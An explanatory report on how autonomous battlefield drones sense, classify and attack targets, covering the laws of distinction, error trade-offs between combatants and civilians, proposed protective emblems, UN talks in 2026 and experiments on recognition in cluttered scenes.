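# Perception, sensing and software verification in autonomous battlefield robots

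## How a battlefield robot gets from a sensor signal to an attack

Battlefield robots are uncrewed aircraft, vehicles, boats and gun mounts that carry sensors, a computer and often a weapon. Remote operators still steer most of them. Some are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Perception means inferring from sensor data what is in front of the machine. Software verification means checking that the machine's programs do what their written specification requires. A weapon can misidentify a tractor as a tank, or identify the tractor correctly and fire anyway because of an error in its code.

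A weapon can get from a sensor signal to an attack without advanced AI. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, described all such weapons as a chain of sensor, analysis and force. A landmine fits this description. Its spring is the sensor, and a common anti-personnel mine explodes when something presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. That condition is the mine's target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon will apply force. Both a soldier's foot and a child's foot match it. A modern drone does far more computing between sensing and applying force, but there is still a gap between what its target profile describes and what the user intends to attack.

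### One drone, from camera to impact

Ukraine builds great numbers of small quadcopters called first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the picture from the drone's camera. One Ukrainian company sells a kit for them called ZIR, a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap. The kit appears in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers.

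The chain starts with sensing. The camera's chip turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second, and the later stages receive only that grid. The farther away an object is, the fewer pixels it covers. ZIR can lock on to a target from 1,000 metres. At that range, a camera with a 30-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide captures a scene about 536 metres across, so each pixel covers about 84 centimetres. A seven-metre vehicle seen from the side is eight pixels long, and a standing person is less than one pixel wide. At 100 metres, the vehicle is 84 pixels long and the person is about six pixels wide.

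Detection software searches the grid for regions that might be objects of interest. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a position in the picture but no label yet. Many neural networks detect and label objects together, but the boxes and labels are still separate outputs. If detection misses a person standing beside a truck, the later stages receive no box for that person and don't account for them.

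The boxes go to a classifier, software that assigns a sensed object to one of a set of categories, usually with a confidence score. For one box it might return 0.72 for "truck", 0.21 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.07 for "car". The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the process as comparing camera images with examples uploaded beforehand, and adds that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator does. A neural network retains these examples only as numerical weights, so nobody can look up which ones produced a given score. The list of categories matters as much as the scores, because an object that belongs to none of them still tends to be assigned to the one it most resembles.

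To steer, the robot needs more than a label for a single frame, so tracking software matches boxes from frame to frame and estimates the object's position, speed and next position. The label, position and predicted path together form a track. If two trucks cross behind a tree, the software can match them incorrectly, and the track then follows the wrong truck under the old label.

The decision stage takes a track and either permits an attack or does not. CEPA, a European security think tank, describes a strike by Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade in which a reconnaissance drone picked up movement at a tree line and an enemy vehicle appeared on the operator's screen. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered the attack. A second drone launched about 20 kilometres from the target and kept its target lock despite a patchy radio link. In an autonomous weapon, permission comes from a target profile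 instead of a person watching a screen, and the profile might require the category "tank", a score above 0.9 and a position inside a set zone.

Guidance then converts the track into motor commands. If the target drifts left of the centre of the picture, the drone turns left, the camera takes a new frame, and the chain repeats until impact. CSIS puts ZIR's precision at roughly 90 centimetres against targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, considers control at high speed a bigger problem than detection or tracking for drones that chase other aircraft.

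The decision stage receives information about the scene only from the earlier stages, so a wrong label with a score of 0.95 has the same form as a correct label with that score.

### What each sensor can pick up

A visible-light camera is cheap and records shape, colour and markings, which are most of what a person would use to tell an ambulance from an army truck, but it needs light and clear air. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so people and running engines stand out at night, but painted markings may fade into the panel around them. Fog, rain and snow weaken both. The Fourth Law sells a thermal module for spotting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The company says the module detects them at 50 to 1,000 metres, depending on the weather.

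Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, which gives distance and speed in darkness and through cloud. Its transmissions also reveal its position. CSIS reports that Ukrainian crews keep many radars switched off by default to avoid drawing Russian attacks, and that radar works less well against low-flying aircraft. Lidar works the same way with laser pulses and measures distance and shape very precisely. Its range on small drones is short. For example, the lidar unit in The Fourth Law's bombing module has a range of 20 or 50 metres.

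Microphones are cheap and transmit nothing. Each station in Ukraine's Zvook network costs about $500, and CSIS puts the stations' range at up to 4.8 kilometres for drones and 6.9 for cruise missiles. But they can only detect a target that makes noise. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, relays an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russian jet drones may get past some of these sensors by making their final approach silently. Radio receivers have a similar limit. Some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears, use them to home in on enemy radars by their radio signature. A receiver can identify a radar type from far away, but it can't detect a radar once the crew turns it off.

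Armies combine sensors partly to cover these gaps. In Ukraine, an alert from Zvook often prompts a crew to turn on a radar for a closer look, so if Zvook's microphones miss the drone, the radar may stay off.

### Who chooses the target

Remote control, last-mile autonomy and autonomous target selection can all run on much the same hardware. They differ in who or what makes the decisions between sensing and attack.

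Under remote control, a person watches the video, finds the target and flies the drone into it. Jamming can break the control link, often in the last seconds, when the drone is low and the signal is weak. Last-mile autonomy lets software steer the drone through the end of its attack on a target a person has chosen. DroneXL (2026) describes The Fourth Law's version, in which the operator selects a target up to 1,000 metres away and the drone finishes the attack even if it loses all contact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that humans still have a significant role in all systems now deployed, above all in choosing the target.

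However, the human choice of target can be out of date by the time the drone arrives. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour takes 45 seconds to cover 1,000 metres. In that time, a passer-by can walk some 60 metres, or the crew of a vehicle can climb out with their hands up. If the link is down, nobody can call the drone off.

With autonomous target selection, no person picks the individual target. The core problem, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), is that the environment triggers the weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, or the time or place of the attack. The US Navy has deployed one such weapon, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that a sailor normally controls it directly and can switch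 it to an automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a count of 49 existing systems that meet the organization's definition of an autonomous weapon. It describes such weapons as generally built to attack objects, mostly incoming projectiles, in places with few civilians.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, separates drones whose operator picks the target from drones whose operator picks only an area and leaves software to find the aim point. The second kind falls between attacking a chosen target and hunting freely, but it is an autonomous weapon by the definition above, however carefully a person draws the area, because the drone picks its own target. ZIR's makers are working towards this, with missions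 uploaded in advance to find and destroy targets within a set zone. McAuliffe names Russia's V2U drone as a case of autonomous selection, and *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. Those reports are one side's account of its enemy's weapons, and finding a capability in a captured drone does not show how often anyone uses it.

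### Whom the law protects

The law of war limits who or what may be attacked, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, who are broadly the fighting members of armed forces, and on military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage, so a bridge can become one and later stop being one.

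Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer is a lawful target while firing a mortar, but not while selling bread to soldiers. Soldiers are protected when they are hors de combat, or out of the fight, because of surrender, capture or a disabling wound, provided they neither commit a hostile act nor try to escape. Military medical personnel are also protected, although they wear uniform and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the subject, requires the attacker to presume so.

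These categories depend on people's actions and roles, which can't be reliably judged from appearance. An armed man in camouflage, for example, may be a medic. Experts disagree about whether a machine could ever apply such rules. Current products use much cruder categories. CSIS's list of what ZIR can identify includes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. The list, which may be incomplete, has no entry for wounded soldiers, surrendering soldiers or civilians on foot.

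### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the system wrongly classes an object as a target. The weapon may then harm civilians, medics, surrendering soldiers or its own side. A false negative occurs when the system fails to recognise a target, which first endangers the people relying on the weapon. For example, a tank that the system misses can keep firing at their trench. In air defence, those people are often civilians, because a missed drone may hit an apartment block.

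Designers can trade one error for the other. If the weapon attacks only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.9 instead of 0.6, it will usually hit fewer wrong objects and miss more real targets. Article 36 points out the same trade-off in target profiles, where a very narrow profile may fail to match the intended target and a crude one includes things nobody meant to attack.

Published figures seldom show how a product trades missed targets against false alarms. The maker of the Shahed-spotting module claims recognition accuracy of around 80 percent, which combines both kinds of error. CSIS gives Zvook's false positive rate as 1.6 percent but doesn't specify what that is a percentage of. If it is a share of alerts, 16 alerts in every 1,000 are false. If it is a share of the harmless sounds that the microphones pick up, a network that registers 10,000 such sounds a day will produce 160 false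 alarms a day, quite possibly more than the number of real drones. A false alarm from Zvook may mean that a crew turns on a radar unnecessarily. The same rate would be more serious in a weapon that fires on its own alerts, because each false alarm could lead to an attack.

### A correct program with a bad rule

A weapon can attack the wrong vehicle even when it has not misrecognised anything. Suppose an army wants to attack enemy armoured vehicles and specifies that its new weapon should attack any vehicle that is inside the zone and has an engine hotter than 80 degrees. (Article 36 uses a similar case, a weapon that targets engine heat in general.) The programmers implement exactly that. In tests, the weapon attacks a vehicle with an engine at 85 degrees, but not one with an engine at 75 degrees or one with a hot engine outside the zone. The weapon therefore passes verification, which checks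 that a system meets its written specification.

Then a bus drives into the zone with a warm engine, and the weapon destroys it. The sensor measured the heat correctly and the code contains no mistake, but the rule was wrong. Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a system, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour the fault causes when something triggers it. Here the fault is in the specification and the failure is the attack on the bus. In a desert where only tanks drive, the same fault could exist for years without harming anyone. More tests against the specification would not have exposed it, because the specification requires the attack. Exposing it takes validation, which means checking that the specification and the system suit the real task, for instance by finding out what else in the district has a hot engine. If a programmer had typed 8 degrees instead of 80, verification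 would have caught the error in the first test with a cool engine.

The ICRC makes a related distinction between predicting how a weapon will function and predicting the outcome of using it. How the engine-heat weapon functions is entirely predictable, since anyone can read its rule, but a commander who does not know what traffic will pass through the zone cannot predict what the weapon will hit.

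## Arguments and calculations about telling combatants from civilians

The engine-heat weapon hits a bus because heat only stands in for what the army wants to destroy. This problem is worse in rules for attacking people. Few civilian vehicles share a tank's shape, but no camera can record a person's role or reasons for acting. A target profile for people therefore has to use proxies, which are features that sensors can detect and that lawful targets often have. The usual proxies are uniforms, weapons, posture and location.

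Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argued that nobody has a definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into a recognition algorithm. Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for twenty years at a Xerox research centre, presented the paper to governments at a UN meeting in Geneva. The law doesn't supply such a definition, since Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers cope because military rules leave room for judgement on the spot, but programmers have to specify a program's conditions in advance. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey had made a similar case since at least 2008. Suchman cites his article of that year, "Grounds for Discrimination", for the claim that human-level discrimination, which requires common sense, looks computationally intractable.

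Only part of the argument still holds. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2016, and a neural network needs no written definition because it learns from labelled examples. But someone still has to label the examples, and two identical pictures can need different labels. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain stays protected, but one who means to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities, and soldiers may attack. No classifier can tell these cases apart from a video of the theft, however many thefts it trained on. It would need other evidence, such as intercepted calls or weeks of surveillance, and a small drone on a short flight rarely has either.

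### Hard cases for each proxy

Uniforms are most useful for identifying combatants in wars between states. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology and a critic of the argument from proxies, points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that soldiers in such wars usually wear distinctive dress, and holds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. A system that looks only for uniforms would miss a fighter in jeans, and it would also match medics and chaplains, who are protected. Suchman thought that combatants in contemporary wars mostly don't wear uniforms, which fits insurgencies much better than the trench warfare in Ukraine.

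Civilians may carry rifles too, though carrying one seems better evidence because it is at least something the person is doing. A farmer in a country whose government has collapsed may carry a rifle every day to guard against thieves, and Wood accepts that civilians and fighters in such places can look the same and carry the same arms. In a 2019 policy note on targeting people, Article 36 said that detecting a firearm is not enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. That seems too strong for a man in enemy uniform firing from a trench, though it seems right about the farmer.

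A weapon profile also misses people who take part without carrying a weapon, such as a lookout or someone who directs mortar fire by phone. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. None of the soldiers was willing to shoot her. A robot looking for rifles would not have shot her either, but only because it could not recognise scouting, and a robot that could recognise it might have killed her, perhaps lawfully.

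Posture matters most for soldiers who have stopped fighting. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one make similar movements, as the ICRC notes, and a few frames of video may not be enough to tell them apart. A white flag is also ambiguous, since the ICRC counts the United States and Canada among the states that read it as a wish to talk, and France and Belgium among those that read it as surrender.

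A wounded soldier still holding a rifle is even harder to classify. A soldier lying unconscious with a hand on the grip is protected, but one who is still aiming despite a shattered leg is not. On a drone's thermal camera, both of them and an unhurt soldier lying in ambush may all appear as a warm shape on the ground.

Location is the crudest proxy for combatant status. A profile that treats everyone in a trench system as the enemy also includes medics, prisoners and anyone trying to surrender. Who a person is seen with is not a much better proxy. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier concludes that someone is a civilian after seeing the charity Médecins Sans Frontières help them. The conclusion is true, but the soldier has no good grounds for it, because the charity also treats fighters.

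Combining proxies helps. A system that checks for an enemy uniform, a rifle and a front-line trench together will correctly classify most of the people who match. Many of those it misclassifies will be wounded or surrendering soldiers, who can match on all three.

People also make these mistakes when they rely on proxies. In what were known as signature strikes, American drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because the men showed characteristics associated with terrorist activity. Article 36 reports the criticism that the categories behind these strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. People took part in all of these attacks, so human involvement does not by itself prevent the errors that a bad profile causes.

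### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

The ICRC's objection concerns timing as much as recognition. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, but the user of an autonomous weapon activates it without knowing what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. A commander can perhaps do that for warships or missiles, whose status will not change within an hour. But a truck that carried soldiers in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon, and a soldier who is a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds.

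The ICRC derives two proposed rules from this. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, which are military however they are being used at the time. The ICRC is also concerned about scale, because a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness might leave no survivors, and the law has long forbidden fighting on that basis.

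Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the duty to verify a target continues after the weapon is activated, whereas the ICRC suggests that the user can discharge all of it beforehand. Military staff select targets by starting with a pool of candidates and narrowing it by operational and legal criteria until a few are approved. An autonomous weapon takes over only the end of this process, when it matches what it senses against a profile that people wrote. Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual target. Nobody can finish the last part of verification until the weapon has found something.

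It isn't clear whom this helps. If the duty continues when no person is watching, the machine must do some of the verifying, but the ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgements. If a person stays in contact with the weapon, it is no longer autonomous in the sense that matters. The machine may have little to verify when the targets are enemy tanks, because lawyers can settle most of the question beforehand. When the targets are people, it would also have to check whether a particular soldier has just raised both hands, and whether machines can do this is the point in dispute.

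### Whether the law binds the weapon or its user

Wood's main reply to critics is that the rule of distinction governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. Rifles and artillery shells cannot tell a soldier from a child, but both are legal. A weapon that recognises surrender badly may be unlawful to use in one place and lawful in another, so Wood thinks distinction cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons.

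Wood also thinks that the law requires less inference about people's intentions than critics suppose. It protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and soldiers do that with recognised gestures, such as dropping their weapons and raising their hands. According to Wood, machines can recognise these gestures reliably, and some systems already include the function. In civil wars, where fighters look like civilians, an autonomous weapon could hold fire until someone uses a weapon in a hostile way. Wood concedes that this would miss lookouts and people laying bombs. The restriction would make the system safer for civilians but less useful to the army using it.

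For wounded soldiers, Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War under which courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screaming and has to take account of it, but a helicopter crew firing from a distance cannot hear it, and the law does not expect them to. This is a fair account of how the law treats pilots, but it may not excuse small drones, because a quadcopter hovering ten metres above a wounded man can have a much better view of him than a helicopter crew would. If a weapon's distance and sensors determine what anyone can expect of it, as Wood says, close-range drones should have to meet a fairly high standard.

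Wood's hardest case is a command centre in a city, full of officers but also holding five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone inside or send in an armed autonomous drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to choose the drone over the bomb.

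One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone selects the cleaner as a target and shoots. Wood answers that a machine is not an agent and cannot attack anybody. In both cases, the human attacker directs the weapon at the command centre and foresees some civilian deaths.

How to classify the shot at the cleaner depends largely on what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a specific person as a separate attack, which makes the shot an attack on a civilian. On Wood's view, it is incidental harm in an attack on a building. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle the matter, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. Sari's analysis seems to fit the ICRC's approach better, at least if the drone's task is really to find individual people in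 combat dress inside the building.

The example also depends heavily on comparing the drone with a bomb. If the attacker could instead send soldiers who could recognize a mop, or wait until the cleaners had gone home, the same drone might be the worse choice.

### The same weapon in different places

In 2013, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, applied Wood's point about use to an extreme case. They argued that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants at all could still be lawful where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

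The chance that a person flagged as a combatant really is one depends on the proportion of combatants in the area. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants, but it also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 28 percent of the 68 people it flags are combatants, so a weapon that fired on every flag would direct most of its attacks at civilians.

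Now suppose that half of the 1,000 people are combatants. The same classifier flags 475 combatants and 25 civilians, so 95 percent of the flagged people are combatants.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

If *p* is the fraction of people who are combatants and *a* is the classifier's accuracy on each group, the share of flagged people who are combatants is *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, most flagged people are civilians, because there are so many more civilians to misclassify.

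A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy in every row of the table. In the village with 20 combatants, a program that labelled everybody a civilian would be 98 percent accurate. For 95 percent of its flags there to be correct, a classifier that still caught 19 combatants could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians, an accuracy of 99.9 percent on civilians.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose another sensor, also 95 percent accurate on each group, checks everyone the first has flagged. About 18 combatants and two or three civilians remain flagged, so 88 percent of the flags are now correct. But the second check adds little if both sensors are likely to make the same mistake, as two cameras pointed at the same mop are.

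The 95 percent figure is an assumption, and only experiments can supply real rates. Assuming the same figure everywhere is probably also too generous to the classifier. Where farmers carry rifles, it will wrongly flag a larger share of civilians, and those are often the places where combatants are a small minority. The user may also not know the proportion of combatants to civilians. If villagers flee through the front line an hour after the weapon is activated, conditions shift from those in the bottom row of the table towards those in the middle row.

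The arithmetic supports Schmitt and Thurnher on civilians, since a weapon can't mistake a civilian for a combatant where there are no civilians. But an empty desert can still contain wounded and surrendering soldiers, and the mix of civilians and combatants is irrelevant in their case. Suchman doubts that the empty battlefield is a useful model, because the edges of combat zones have become more fluid.

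Armies can also try to create an empty battlefield by ordering everyone out. Article 36 warns that anyone found inside such a zone may then have to show that they are not a target, even though the law puts the burden of proof on the attacker. Some residents, often elderly ones, tend to stay after evacuation orders, and they would struggle to show a drone that they are not targets.

### Compared with frightened soldiers

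The American roboticist Ronald Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry, and who shoot early because waiting might kill them. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire until it is surer of its target. Arkin hopes that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he has designed software meant to restrain the robots.

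Humans have a poor record of telling combatants from civilians. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured. In some, commanders knowingly accepted the harm for a military gain, but in the vast majority, someone missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. These errors occurred even in militaries that reviewed the legality of every strike.

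A count of such incidents is good evidence that people often fail to tell combatants from civilians, but rather weak evidence that machines would do better. It leaves out the decisions soldiers got right, so it gives no error rate to compare with a classifier's. Often the mistakes came from reading hostile intent into innocent behaviour or tying intelligence to the wrong person or place. A robot's calm might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, but it wouldn't help a robot that had been given the wrong address. Every weapon running the same flawed classifier is also prone to repeat its mistakes.

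Article 36 dismisses Arkin's proposal as an imaginary fix that relies on unspecified future technology. That is a little unfair, because engineers can already build restraint into a robot, though it will then miss some targets. A stronger objection is that remote control provides much of the benefit of taking the frightened soldier out of the firefight without autonomy, as long as the video link holds. A pilot who flies a drone from a bunker is in much less danger than a soldier on patrol and can also wait before firing.

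### Emblems that machines can read

If sensors cannot detect that people are protected, perhaps those people could transmit a signal of their status. The red cross and red crescent show protected status visually, but Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may miss them.

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, proposed a protective emblem that weapons could detect. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the source of the signal and look up the position in a database of protected sites. It would then query a radio tag at the hospital and, if the tag responded, break off the attack and leave.

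This is technically plausible for fixed sites, but its designers list serious difficulties. An enemy could jam the hospital's signal, or put a copy of it on an ammunition depot. Digital certificates would help against copies, and the ICRC could issue and revoke them, but a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a simple radio tag holds about one. The weapon may also have no link to the database, and probably won't if it is being jammed. A drone that turns away might never report why, so its owners could not find out whether the emblem was genuine. Every army would need to fit the receivers, and one that switched them off could claim that the software had failed.

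People on the move are a bigger problem, because a wounded soldier can't carry a radar beacon. For them, Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the scheme by putting a radio tag on every hand-held weapon and protecting anyone without one. They recognise that this requires every manufacturer to take part and somebody to refit all existing weapons. Even then, fighters would have a strong reason to cut off their tags, because doing so would protect them from every machine that obeyed the rule. The tags' transmissions would also help the enemy find soldiers who kept them. An armed farmer or an unconscious soldier with a rifle would still count as a target.

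Hinck and colleagues also propose using pose estimation, in which software infers a body's position from images, to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. This method again relies on posture as a proxy, so it has all the same hard cases.

The best argument for an emblem comes from attacks on hospitals whose locations were already known. In 2015, American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that had reported its position and was on their no-strike list. Devitt and colleagues found that most attacks on hospitals in Yemen happened during dynamic targeting, when forces choose targets at short notice. A weapon could check the list every time, even when a hurried crew may not.

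No such emblem is in use on the battlefield. The digital emblem described in the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* signals protection in cyberspace. The project's second phase, which aims to flag hospitals and similar bodies to protect them from cyberattacks, began in July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Any emblem for drones would also need a rule that its absence is not evidence that someone is a combatant, since nearly all civilians would lack one.

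### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument by 2026 but had not decided its legal nature.

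The draft would restrict unpredictable weapons more than the targeting of people. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. It would also call for testing in realistic and varied conditions. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included a clause limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed restoring that clause and banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording about presence, proximity and contact follows the ban on anti-personnel mines.

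In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva the following month, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

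The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

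The decision came early on November 21, 2026. Anews reports that the expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

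## Controlled experiments on recognition in cluttered scenes

How close real software comes to the 95 percent accuracy assumed for the village depends first on how large a person appears in the image. A camera with the same 640-pixel-wide image as the one assumed for ZIR, but a field of view of 20 degrees instead of 30, covers a scene 2 × 1,000 × tan 10°, or about 353 metres, across at a distance of 1,000 metres. A person half a metre wide fills about one pixel of that width. At 100 metres, the same person is about nine pixels wide, and a rifle held side-on, a metre long and five centimetres thick, appears as a line about 18 pixels long and one pixel thick, as does the handle of a spade.

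In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, worked out how much detail human observers need for such tasks. Johnson measured detail in line pairs, meaning the number of pairs of dark and light stripes that an observer could just make out across the target's narrow side. About one line pair was enough to detect an object half the time. Recognising its class, such as a truck or a person, took four, and identifying it, for instance as one model of tank and not another, took 6.4. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each line pair, which gives these distances for the camera above:

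| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Greatest distance for a person 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2 | 454 m |
| Recognition | 4 | 8 | 113 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 13 | 71 m |

The criteria are a rough historical guide. They describe when human observers succeed half the time in scenes with little clutter. Modern software can also use colour and movement, but it still depends heavily on size.

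Researchers score detectors mainly on recall, the share of real objects that the software finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision (AP) combines the two into one figure between 0 and 100 percent. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

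*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detector on 3,316 frames of military footage that no public model had trained on. The footage showed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, sometimes behind trees or in rain. On people who filled more than 96 by 96 pixels, every off-the-shelf model reached an average precision of at least 58 percent. On objects filmed from the air and smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, no model passed 10 percent, even after extra training on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities.

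The 10 percent figure somewhat understates the models' performance. It averages over overlap requirements of up to 95 percent, and some boxes scored lower because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a tank is there. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the comparison can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

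### How clutter hides a target

The effect of partial concealment on recognition depends on its pattern. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey bars, streaks like rain or specks like snow, and increased the covered area in steps of 5 percent. They tested versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures to written descriptions. One version classified 81 percent of the clean photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when bars hid about 80 percent of the picture, and by 60 points when streaks hid the same area. Bars leave whole wheels and turrets visible, while streaks break up every edge, so a tank half hidden by a barn may be easier to classify than one behind thin, scattered twigs.

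Smoke and dust scatter and absorb light, which lowers the contrast of the whole scene. Van Woerden and colleagues list both as battlefield problems but simulated neither, and grey specks are a poor substitute for either. A thermal camera often sees through thin haze better than an ordinary one because fine particles scatter less of the longer-wavelength radiation it detects. Thick dust can block both cameras, and fires fill a thermal image with hot shapes.

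Thermal crossover occurs when a target and its background give off the same amount of heat, so the target fades from the image however sharp the camera is. It tends to happen in the morning and evening, because materials warm and cool at different speeds. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) gives the example of water, which looks cooler than the surrounding land by day and warmer after sunset. The contrast between water and land must therefore reach zero at some point in between.

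In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) measured how thermal crossover affects software that detects small drones, not people. Their detector missed 38 percent of drones when there was no crossover and 65 percent when there was. Crossover may not explain the whole difference, since the affected drones may also have been smaller or in front of busier backgrounds.

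Unusual viewing angles hide features that most training pictures show. From directly above, a person appears as a head and shoulders, with the legs barely visible. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that one standard detector lost 50 percent of its performance and another lost 30 percent when researchers moved them from ground-level to aerial photographs. The angle explains only part of the loss, because people also appear smaller in aerial photographs.

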